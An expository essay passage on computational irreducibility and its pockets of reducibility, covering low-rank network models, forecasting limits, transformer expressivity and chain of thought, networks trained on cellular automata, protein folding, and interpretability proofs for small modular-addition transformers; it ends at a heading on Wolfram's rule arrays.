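Many complex systems have no grid and no obvious conserved quantities. Their parts, such as people who infect one another or neurons that excite one another, form an irregular network. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) tested a common assumption about these networks. It represented each network as a matrix *W*, whose entries give how strongly each part influences each other part. If *x* lists the states of the parts, *Wx* lists the total input each part receives.

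The rank of *W* is the number of independent combinations of states that affect these inputs. Suppose the influence of person *j* on person *i* is always *j*'s infectiousness multiplied by *i*'s susceptibility. Each person's input is then their own susceptibility multiplied by a total that is the same for everyone. The matrix has rank one, and that total is enough to find the inputs for a million people.

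Real networks are rarely this simple, and Thibeault and colleagues found that their rank is often close to the number of parts. But a matrix can have full rank even if most of the combinations hardly matter. Its singular values measure the strength of each combination, and keeping only the largest ones gives the best approximation of any chosen rank. Thibeault and colleagues calculated them for 679 real networks of ten kinds, including wiring diagrams of nervous systems, interactions between molecules in cells, ecosystems and social networks. In most, the singular values fell rapidly. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, was generally less than 10 per cent of the number of parts.

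That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because purely random networks can also have a low stable rank. If 1,000 parts are linked at random, with about 100 links each, the stable rank is only about 10. But the squares of the ten largest singular values add up to only about an eighth of the sum of all the squares. The rest is spread over hundreds of smaller singular values, so a model with ten variables would leave out most of the detail about which parts are linked. Thibeault and colleagues also report other measures of effective rank, some of which are always at least as large as the stable rank.

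They then tested what low rank implies for behaviour, using an epidemic among 327 high-school students, a worm's network of 297 neurons, 838 gut microbes and an artificial neural network with 669 units. They replaced the original variables with a smaller number of weighted sums and measured the error in the predicted rates of change. The error generally fell as they kept more singular values. With enough variables, the reduced models reproduced behaviours such as the start of an epidemic and a repeating cycle in the artificial network. The reduction is exact if the reduced model has as many variables as the rank of the matrix and each part would decay at the same rate without input.

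A low-rank system can still be chaotic, since three variables are enough for chaos, and a small error in the rates of change can then grow into a large error later. Reducing the number of variables can also make the rule longer. In the epidemic model, infection passes between pairs of people, but the reduced equations contain interactions among three variables at once. With 30 variables, these interactions have 27,000 coefficients. Thibeault and colleagues warn that effective ranks are often a non-negligible share of the number of parts, and that carelessly assuming low rank can oversimplify a system. Their analysis also leaves out networks that adapt as they run.

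### Do physical laws depend on the observer?

Wolfram extends his account of gases to physical laws in general. He thinks these laws are the pockets of reducibility that observers with limited computing power can notice.

The observer's limits explain why people use averages, but not why certain averages obey laws, which also depends on the structure of the system. Two people with the same computing power can do the same averaging calculation, one on an HPP gas and the other on an FHP gas. Only the person averaging the FHP gas will see a proper fluid, because the two models have different directions of motion and different collisions.

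Jonathan Gorard, who has worked on Wolfram's project to derive physics from simple rules applied to a network, once held a similar view, regarding general relativity and quantum mechanics as examples of reducibility. According to The Last Theory's *Why I changed my mind about computational irreducibility with Jonathan Gorard* (2023), he now thinks they are consequences of irreducibility. One idea he mentions is molecular chaos, the assumption that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are unrelated. Physicists use this assumption to derive the equations of fluid flow. Irreducibility could help to justify it, because if no simple pattern connects the molecules, no systematic effect should disturb the averages.

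But irreducibility itself does not seem necessary. Molecules that never collide and only bounce off the walls of a box also obey *pV* = *nRT*, although a formula gives the position of each one at any time. In the hopping model, the bell curve comes from random hops and involves no hard computation. Computational difficulty is not sufficient either, since predicting the particles of an HPP gas is P-complete and its averages still behave wrongly. Gorard's view is plausible if irreducibility is one of several ways to produce enough disorder for averaging to work.

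Sornette (2008) argues in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* that irreducibility doesn't hamper physics because physicists only ask for approximate answers, and he believes the same is true of every natural and social science with empirical foundations. He relies on Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining of Rule 110, which only produces a blank row. Fluids are much better evidence for his point about physics, but they don't support extending it to economies, which have no obvious counterpart to the conservation of momentum.

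### Weather forecasts

A weather forecast can fail because forecasters don't know the starting state accurately enough, or because the computation takes too long. A faster computer only helps with the second problem. Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, since a thousand is about ten doublings, but running the same forecast a thousand times faster would not extend it.

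There may also be an absolute limit to how far ahead better measurements let us forecast, because errors spread faster among small features of the weather than among large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, and each step at a smaller scale takes 60 per cent as long as the one above it. The total time is 5 + 3 + 1.8 + … days, which never exceeds 12.5 days, however small the original error. Meteorologists usually put the real limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

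Averages can remain predictable for longer. Sornette argues that the butterfly effect (the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones) doesn't prevent forecasts of large, organised weather patterns months or even years ahead. This is reasonable for some averages, such as the difference between summer and winter, but it doesn't let us forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

Models that learn from past data can greatly reduce the computation needed. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) forecast Arctic sea ice from monthly satellite records. Their model has at most 510 variables and trained on a laptop in under a second. IceNet, a neural network for the same task, has 44 million weights and took more than a day to train on a graphics processor. The smaller model better predicted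 which areas would be open water two to six months ahead, and also outperformed a leading physics-based model from the European weather centre.

Most of the useful patterns in the ice data are simple, including the average ice cover, its yearly cycle and a slow decline with a decay time of 233 months. The forecasts still become less accurate in summer, and Colbrook and colleagues note that atmospheric chaos and errors in the observations limit any forecast, however much data the model learns from. A model that needs little computing power can help forecasters cope with this uncertainty, because they can run it from many slightly different starting states and see how far the results diverge.

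### What data cannot reveal

So far the rules or equations have mostly been known. When they are unknown, we have to infer them from observations, and Colbrook and colleagues proved that this also has limits. They studied the Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of a system change from one step to the next. If a clock hand turns by the same angle at each step, a suitable measurement of its position is multiplied by the same number each time. A system's spectrum is, roughly, the set of all such multipliers, including those that work only approximately. These multipliers give the rates at which patterns in the system oscillate, grow or decay.

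The proof concerns whole classes of systems, such as reversible, continuous systems on a disc that preserve area, as an idealised frictionless system does. For this class, no method is guaranteed to approach the right spectrum as it collects more data, and a method that uses randomness can't be guaranteed to succeed with a probability above 50 per cent. The difficulty is knowing when there is enough data. Colbrook and colleagues construct adversarial systems that fit everything observed so far but have a different spectrum.

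The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists reveal limits of AI* reported that some problems are impossible to solve even with unlimited data. That is too strong for the problems in the paper, because a method can succeed if it increases different kinds of data in the right order. For example, it can collect ever more observations of a fixed set of measurements until the estimate settles, then enlarge the set and start again. Mathematicians call each of these endless refinements a limit, and the number required depends on what is already known:

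| What is known about the system | Successive limits needed |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume, and there is a known bound on how abruptly it can vary | 1 |
| Only one of these two facts | 2 |
| Only that it is continuous | 3 |

With one limit, the method also gives an error bound, so its users know how far off the answer could be. With two or three, it eventually succeeds in theory, but nobody can tell at any finite stage whether the earlier limits have settled. The result doesn't rule out a method designed for one particular system, or good short-term forecasts made without finding the spectrum.

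Colbrook and colleagues also considered whether a system has any measurement that changes by exactly a fixed multiplier other than 1. A compact description can use such measurements to represent complicated motion as a few simple oscillations. Even for smooth, volume-preserving systems with a known bound on how abruptly they vary, no method with a single limit can always determine whether such a measurement exists. Approximate versions are easier to find and come with error bounds. Colbrook and colleagues used these for the sea ice forecasts.

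## Can a neural network learn to skip the steps of a computation?

Engineers often train a neural network on the results of a slow simulation, hoping the network will go straight from the starting state to the answer. Learned weather and sea ice models already do this fairly well. But running a network is also a computation, and most networks can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence. This limits which processes they can shortcut, however long they train.

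### How many steps a transformer can take

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, works on a series of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or the cells of an automaton. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. A layer processes all the tokens at once, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. A transformer with 50 layers therefore does about 50 rounds of work in sequence for each output, whether its input has ten tokens or a million.

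Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a circuit of threshold gates can compute anything such a transformer can. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the input's length, but the number of layers stays fixed. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the transformer's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to number the tokens.

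Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so it almost certainly lies outside this class. If a fixed-depth transformer could find a cell's colour for every number of steps *t* and every starting row, a computer could solve every problem in P using memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. Most theorists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. The assumption is at least as safe as the assumption that P and NC differ, because P and NC would be the same if so little memory were enough.

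In Rule 90, by contrast, a cell's colour after 100 steps is the XOR of eight starting cells, which two layers of threshold gates can compute. The first layer has eight gates, which test whether at least one of the eight cells is black, at least two, and so on. If three cells are black, the first three gates output 1. The second layer is a single gate that receives the outputs of the odd-numbered gates unchanged and those of the even-numbered gates flipped. It receives five 1s if the number of black cells is odd and four if it is even, so a threshold of five gives the right colour. A circuit for any other *t* also needs only two layers, though it may be wider.

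The limit on Rule 110 applies only to exact answers and sufficiently long inputs. A lookup table for five steps of Rule 110 has 2,048 entries, which a modest network can store. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may solve small cases of hard problems easily, and their theorem doesn't establish the input size at which a particular network will start to fail.

### Writing out the steps

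A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results before it answers, a method called chain of thought. The model produces one token at a time and adds each to its input, so every extra token requires another pass through all the layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer that writes *t* intermediate tokens can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including predicting Rule 110. If it grows only logarithmically, they gain very little, and P-complete problems remain out of reach under the same conjecture. These results concern slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. A more recent survey,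 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

With chain of thought, a transformer can compute Rule 110 correctly by running the automaton step by step, but this saves no work. To find one cell after 100 steps, it can start with the 201 initial cells that affect that cell and write out the 199 cells they determine in the next row, then 197, and so on down to one. That takes 10,000 tokens, each of which depends on only three earlier ones.

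Designers can also add serial steps without adding words. One option is to pass the network's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, which *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses. Another is to use more layers for longer inputs. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a number of layers that grows logarithmically with input length is enough to check whether two points in a graph are connected, which a fixed number can't do under standard conjectures. But logarithmic growth would not be enough for Rule 110 unless P and NC are the same.

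### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to machine learning in general. It proposes that progress on many important problems requires more sequential steps, and that adding parallel computation is not enough. Its examples are cellular automata, the motion of many bodies, sequences of decisions and mathematical questions.

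Some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from other researchers' experiments. On mathematics tests, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter chains that together used as many tokens. In a task with a simulated humanoid robot, a network with eight layers of width 256 outperformed one with four layers of width 4,096. In both cases the networks did better with more depth, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the tasks have no parallel solution.

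Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also proved a theorem about diffusion models, which generate images and other data by starting with noise and removing it over many steps, one after another. They showed that if the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, any problem the model can solve reliably is also in TC⁰, even if the model takes infinitely many steps. This is because the output converges quickly, so a few steps almost reach the answer and the rest only refine it. The theorem doesn't apply if the network is poorly trained or the output becomes more complex as the problem grows.

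However, their claim about Rule 110 goes too far. They write that because the rule is universal, finding a cell's colour requires simulating every step in order, "without shortcuts". Neither universality nor P-completeness implies this, since both are compatible with large parallel speedups. They acknowledge that their hypothesis concerns the hardest cases and that a parallel method might handle most practical cases or give good approximate answers. This is a large concession, because people usually judge a trained network by its performance on typical cases.

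### Shortcuts that transformers do learn

Transformers can learn shortcuts for simpler processes. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and move between them as they read a series of inputs. One example is a light controlled by a single button. If the light starts off, it is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number.

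"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine for *T* inputs with a number of layers proportional to log *T*. Each input can be represented by a table that gives the next state for every present state. We can merge the tables for two neighbouring inputs into one that covers both, then repeat the process with the merged tables. Each round doubles the number of inputs a table can cover, so seven rounds are enough for 100 inputs, because seven doublings give 128.

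This doesn't provide a shortcut for Rule 110, because the tables need an entry for every possible state. The light needs only two entries, but a row of 20 cells needs about a million, and each extra cell doubles the number.

Many machines have even shallower shortcuts. One transformer layer is enough for the light, since attention can count all the presses at once and the small network that follows can check whether the count is odd. A robot that moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end needs two layers. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes splits finite-state machines into simple components. For a large class called solvable machines, these components are counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that keep a value until something overwrites it. For these machines, the number of layers depends on the number of states but not on *T*. One machine outside this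 class tracks the order of five objects as its inputs rearrange them. No fixed number of layers is enough for it unless another standard conjecture is false.

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Liu, Ash and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best network was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences, and more complicated machines needed more layers. With at most 16 layers, these networks couldn't have worked through the 100 inputs at one input per layer. However, training was unstable, and these figures are for the best of 20 attempts.

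The shortcuts also worked poorly on inputs unlike the training data. Accuracy on the light problem fell when button presses became more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. This is probably because the networks counted the presses and had learned only which of the familiar counts were odd. A million random sequences of 100 coin tosses will almost certainly include none with 80 or more heads, so a network trained on them would have no examples of such counts. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each input, stayed perfectly accurate in the same tests. So did transformers that Liu, Ash and colleagues trained to write out each state and to give more weight to recent tokens, but these transformers no longer skipped any steps.

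### Networks trained on cellular automata

Early experiments showed that even one step of a computation can be hard for a network to learn. According to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), Springer and Kenyon (2021) trained networks to predict the next step of the Game of Life. The networks learned it reliably only if they were much wider than the smallest network that can represent the rule. Narrower networks often learned neither the rule nor a shortcut, although the rule can be stated in one sentence. William Gilpin had found a similar problem with depth in related automata.

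Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, tested whether a transformer could look several steps ahead. Despite the title, each cell in his automata depends on five cells instead of three, which gives about 4.3 billion possible rules. The transformer had four layers. It received ten successive rows of 20 cells and had to predict a later row, under a rule that did not appear in its training data. It got 96 per cent of the cells right in the next row, but accuracy fell quickly further ahead:

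| How Burtsev trained the transformer | Cells right two rows ahead | Cells right three or four rows ahead |
|---|---|---|
| To predict only the later row | 80% | under 75% |
| To predict all four following rows at once | 95% | about 75% |
| To predict the later row and the rule | 91% | about 85% |
| To predict the later row when given the rule | nearly 100% | about 75% |

The last line of the table shows that having to work out the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Burtsev then varied the number of layers in the version that predicts all four rows. It needed two layers to predict the next row accurately, four for two rows ahead, seven for three and ten for four. Each extra row took two or three more layers, which suggests that the transformer had learned to apply rules step by step.

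But Burtsev's experiment was very unlikely to reveal a shortcut like the one for Rule 90. Additive rules are so rare among the 4.3 billion rules that his 950,000 training examples probably included none. A shortcut that works for only a few rules would also barely help a network that must handle any rule.

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used a stricter measure of success. In their automata, as in the Game of Life, each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black, which gives 262,144 possible rules. Each network received eight frames of an 8-by-8 grid under an unfamiliar rule and had to produce the next eight. A run counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right.

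A network can predict most cells correctly and still fail to complete many runs, because one wrong cell can spoil the rest of the run. A standard convolutional network, which computes each cell from the patch around it, predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly but completed only 18.9 per cent of runs. LifeGPT, a transformer from earlier work, predicted 99.8 per cent of cells correctly and completed 64 per cent of runs.

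Guo and Liu found that a small change was often enough to fix this. One standard transformer completed 25.8 per cent of runs. It completed 99.9 per cent when they added the cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame to each cell's token. Each token then contained both a neighbourhood and the state it led to, which made the rule much easier to infer. The improved transformer had learned to work out a rule and apply it, but it still produced one frame at a time.

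To see whether a network could skip steps, Guo and Liu trained a small diffusion model on the Game of Life and another on billiards. Each model could generate all eight frames together or finish each frame before starting the next. The weights and the number of passes through the network were the same either way:

| Process | Runs completed with all frames generated together | Runs completed with frames generated in order |
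|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 99.2% | 100% |
| Game of Life | 42.2% | 99.9% |

A billiard ball's later position follows directly from its present position and velocity, so the billiards model could skip ahead. In the Game of Life, each frame depends on the details of the one before. When Guo and Liu made each frame two steps later than the last, the model still completed 99.1 per cent of runs if it generated the frames in order. With four steps between frames, it failed on most runs, whether it generated the frames in order or together. The model had learned the rule and could combine two steps into one, a constant-factor saving like that of a two-step table. Guo and Liu note that generating the frames together could work in principle if each pass corrected one more frame, but the model did not learn to do this in training.

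Other recent experiments concern learning the rule. The network in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) learned Rule 110 from correct examples of single steps. The paper argues that this makes the network's design universal, but a network that applies Rule 110 one step at a time still needs a million steps to reach row 1,000,000. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a harder test with Rule 30 and four other rules. The training data omits the results for some neighbourhoods, so the transformer has to infer them from their effects on later rows. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses Rule 110 to test whether language models can carry out long serial computations, because nobody knows of an efficient general parallel shortcut for it.

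### Wolfram's argument about AI and science

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that no amount of training can overcome irreducibility, because his Principle of Computational Equivalence applies to trained networks as well. A network can therefore skip steps only where a computation has a pocket of reducibility. But he expects networks to find pockets that people have missed, because networks can train on kinds of data that our senses never encounter, such as the motions of molecules.

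Wolfram tested whether a neural network could predict a cellular automaton whose pattern has both regular and complicated parts. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 weights, and it trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Given the first part of a run, it predicted the simple regions correctly but was only vaguely right about the rest, and once a prediction went wrong, its errors grew. Another network had to compress pictures of a cellular automaton into two numbers and reconstruct them. After 10 million examples, its reconstructions were still very rough. A third network, trained on three bodies moving under gravity, did fairly well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones. Wolfram takes the failure on complicated paths as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

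A network's failure to predict a system is weak evidence that the system is computationally irreducible, because networks also fail at easy problems. In the same essay, Wolfram trained networks on part of a sine curve. They reproduced that part but couldn't continue it, although a sine curve has a simple formula. Springer and Kenyon's networks had trouble with a single step of the Game of Life. Wolfram's cellular automaton network may also have had too few layers. If it needed about three layers per step, as Burtsev's transformer did, its 59 layers would cover only about 20 steps.

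Wolfram says that a network able to solve the three-body problem immediately would have shown that the problem is reducible. The claim that networks can't break irreducibility is therefore true by definition, and no network's success could count against it. It would be more useful to test the claim that much of what scientists want to know lies outside any pocket of reducibility.

### Protein folding

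Protein structure prediction is probably the most impressive case of a network skipping a physical process. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Each step of a detailed simulation of its atoms covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would take about 500 billion steps. Networks such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shape from the amino acid sequence without simulating the folding.

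This isn't a counterexample to irreducibility, because the network predicts only the protein's final shape, not where each atom was halfway through folding. A protein can often reach the same shape by many different paths, so the network can predict that shape without following the path, just as we can predict that a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl will settle at the bottom without tracking how it rolls. Also, nobody has proved that protein folding is irreducible.

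The network also relies heavily on its training data, which includes thousands of protein shapes measured in laboratories. Wolfram thinks much of its success comes from matching pieces of a new protein to pieces in this data and joining them in plausible ways. He suspects it has also found previously unknown regularities. In his examples, the predictions agree well with experiments for proteins with simple structures but often much less well for complicated ones. He is unsure how well the network would do on random sequences of amino acids. Natural proteins are far from random, since evolution tends to preserve sequences that fold reliably. This pocket of reducibility therefore seems to combine a predictable aspect of folding, the final shape, with a favourable set of starting states, the natural proteins.

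Wolfram also suggests that networks do well here partly because people decide what counts as a correct answer, as they do when they judge whether a picture shows a cat. This is less convincing, because although people choose to ask about the overall shape rather than the position of every atom, laboratory measurements determine whether the answer is right.

Before these networks existed, folding would have looked like a good candidate for irreducibility, because simulating it took an enormous amount of computation and nobody had a formula for the result. Many other processes that scientists can currently study only by simulation look irreducible for the same reasons, and some of them may also have large pockets of reducibility.

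## Can a small trained network be described completely and briefly?

A trained network is a complex system. Anyone who has its weights can run it, but a list of several hundred thousand numbers doesn't explain how the network gets its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to replace such lists with short accounts of the algorithms that networks have learned. Their best-known success is an account of a small transformer that does a kind of clock arithmetic.

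### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained this transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

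For each pair *a* and *b*, the network gives a score to every possible answer *c* and chooses the highest. Nanda and colleagues found that the scores closely follow a sum of five waves:

score(*c*) ≈ Σ *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each *α*ₖ is a fixed number that sets the strength of one wave. To compute the waves, the network uses its first weights to turn *a* into the sine and cosine of 2π*ka*/113, which amounts to placing the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, each *k*/113 of a turn from the last. It does the same with *b*. The attention and neuron layers then combine the two with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives the position of *a* + *b* on each circle. The last weights use a similar identity to compare that position with every *c*.

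The right answer always gets the highest score. If *c* is right, *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If *c* is wrong, the difference isn't a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, *k* times the difference isn't a multiple either, so every cosine is less than 1. One wave would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With *k* = 14 alone, the answers eight places away from the right one score 0.998. Using several waves widens the gap, because an answer that scores high on one usually scores low on others. If all five waves are equally strong, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 places away, score 2.59.

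A complete table of answers has 12,769 entries, while the formula needs only the number 113, five frequencies and five strengths. The instruction to add and then subtract 113 if necessary is even shorter and gives the same answers. But the formula also describes how the network reaches those answers, and it accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in 1.4 million scores, one for each choice of *a*, *b* and *c*. It is also fast, replacing more than 200,000 multiplications with 565 cosines. It has few variables because the scores depend almost entirely on ten combinations of the 512 neurons' outputs, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

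Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network and measuring its loss, which is lower when the network is more confident in the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten combinations from the neurons' outputs, the network did worse than uniform guessing. They also replaced 433 of the neurons with simple formulas, each using the waves of a single frequency. This raised the already tiny loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

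These tests are convincing evidence that the network uses the waves to compute its answers, but they do not show that the description is complete. The formula performs better than the network, so it must leave out something the network does, in this case the other 5 per cent of the variation in the scores.

### Similar networks, different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. The Clock algorithm, the one that Nanda and colleagues described, requires multiplying waves, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to always weight both inputs equally, the networks tended to use the other algorithm, which they named Pizza.

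On an ordinary clock face, the Pizza algorithm would take the point halfway between the two numbers. The pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 5 and 9 all add up to 2 on the clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 1, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 7. Each possible sum therefore has its own line through the centre, and the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which are easier for ordinary neurons to compute than products.

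The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8 per cent of the time, and three circles did so 91.4 per cent of the time. This weakness also helps to identify the algorithm, because the network gives right answers lower scores when the two inputs are nearly opposite. After Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

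As Zhong and colleagues strengthened the attention from constant to normal, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Because many of the networks had artificially weakened attention, we can't infer from these figures how common circles are in ordinary transformers. But the figures do show that a network can perform a simple task perfectly without anyone knowing how.

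Later papers have found more similarities among these networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also learn modular addition with a few waves, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different mechanisms. The second paper also mentions an earlier finding that simple networks without attention use every available frequency. For 113 numbers there would be 56 frequencies, but the formula wouldn't be longer, since "every frequency from 1 to 56" is as short as a list of five. If the frequencies had equal strengths, the scores would also be simpler, with 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

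*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why training finds waves so reliably in two-layer networks by appealing to a lottery-ticket mechanism. The general idea is that some parts of a randomly initialised network happen to start closer to a solution than others, and training builds on them.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how complete an explanation of a network is. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Gross and colleagues therefore turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a percentage, and they prove that the network's true accuracy is at least that percentage. A better explanation should allow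 a shorter computation, a higher guaranteed accuracy or both. No understanding is needed to run the network on every input, which gives its exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation, or to guarantee an accuracy of at least 0 per cent, which takes none.

They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no neuron layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so a number that is larger by five gets nearly 500 times as much. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they get, so the largest one dominates.

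There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. One proof reduces the number of cases by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right whenever each remaining place holds either the largest number or copies of one smaller number, it is also right when those places hold a mixture. The proof therefore needs to cover only about 64³ combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. It also calculates the shared parts of the network once and reuses them. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, for instance by treating attention as if it depended only on a number's size. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

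Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, and these four show the trade-off between length and tightness:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Combine three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Combine two at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Combine two at a time, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

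The last column estimates how many more numbers one would have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions are right. Longer proofs generally left more unexplained. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" summarises all 151 networks well, but even the shortest proofs need thousands of further numbers and can't rule out errors on about 30 per cent of inputs. The networks actually make errors on fewer than one input in a thousand.

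Some of this gap arises because the explanation is inexact. Attention doesn't depend on size alone, and proofs of similar length guaranteed higher accuracy for the networks in which it came closest to doing so. But the way a proof handles errors can matter even more. One strategy guaranteed 63 per cent accuracy, while a version with a cruder limit on the same kind of error guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent. A poor guarantee can therefore result from a clumsy proof rather than a wrong explanation.

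The biggest obstacle is errors without structure. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 10, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100. In a network the problem gets worse, because each stage can amplify the errors of the one before. The attention pattern, for example, comes from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. The only way they found to show that the errors cancel was to multiply the matrices out. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for this cancellation. If they are right, a network can have a short, nearly correct description but no short proof that it is nearly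 correct.

### Proofs for networks that add

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found "completely understandable". But in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out a large gap in the explanation, which covered what goes into the neuron layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. For Pizza networks, Zhong and colleagues had checked this conversion only by trying every input, which amounts to replacing the layer with a lookup table.

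Yip and colleagues explained the missing step for Pizza networks, in which the neurons convert a wave in half the sum of the inputs into a wave in the whole sum. Each neuron receives a wave with its own shift *φ*, passes on the positive part and outputs zero for the rest. The weight from that neuron to each answer *c* also follows a wave, with a shift of almost exactly 2*φ*. The neuron's output multiplied by this weight gives the height of a thin rectangle. The shifts are roughly evenly spaced around the circle, so adding up the rectangles for one frequency approximates the area under a curve. By calculus, that area is exactly two-thirds of the cosine that the network needs for its score.

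This explanation allows a much shorter check. Calculus gives the area for every input at once, so the check only has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve, and the work grows in proportion to the number of weights. The bounds cover the output of the neuron layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful if it keeps the error below 100 per cent of the correct value. This standard is lenient, but a table of the layer's outputs gives no such bound without running every input. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in another 150 transformers.

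Proofs can also distinguish between rival explanations. Two groups had published different accounts of how networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) turned both accounts into proofs for networks trained on permutations of five objects, but neither proof gave a useful guarantee. They then found structure that both groups had missed. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, but the proof was only three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general test, in which the guarantee measures an explanation's accuracy and the computation the proof requires measures its simplicity.

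### Wolfram's rule arrays

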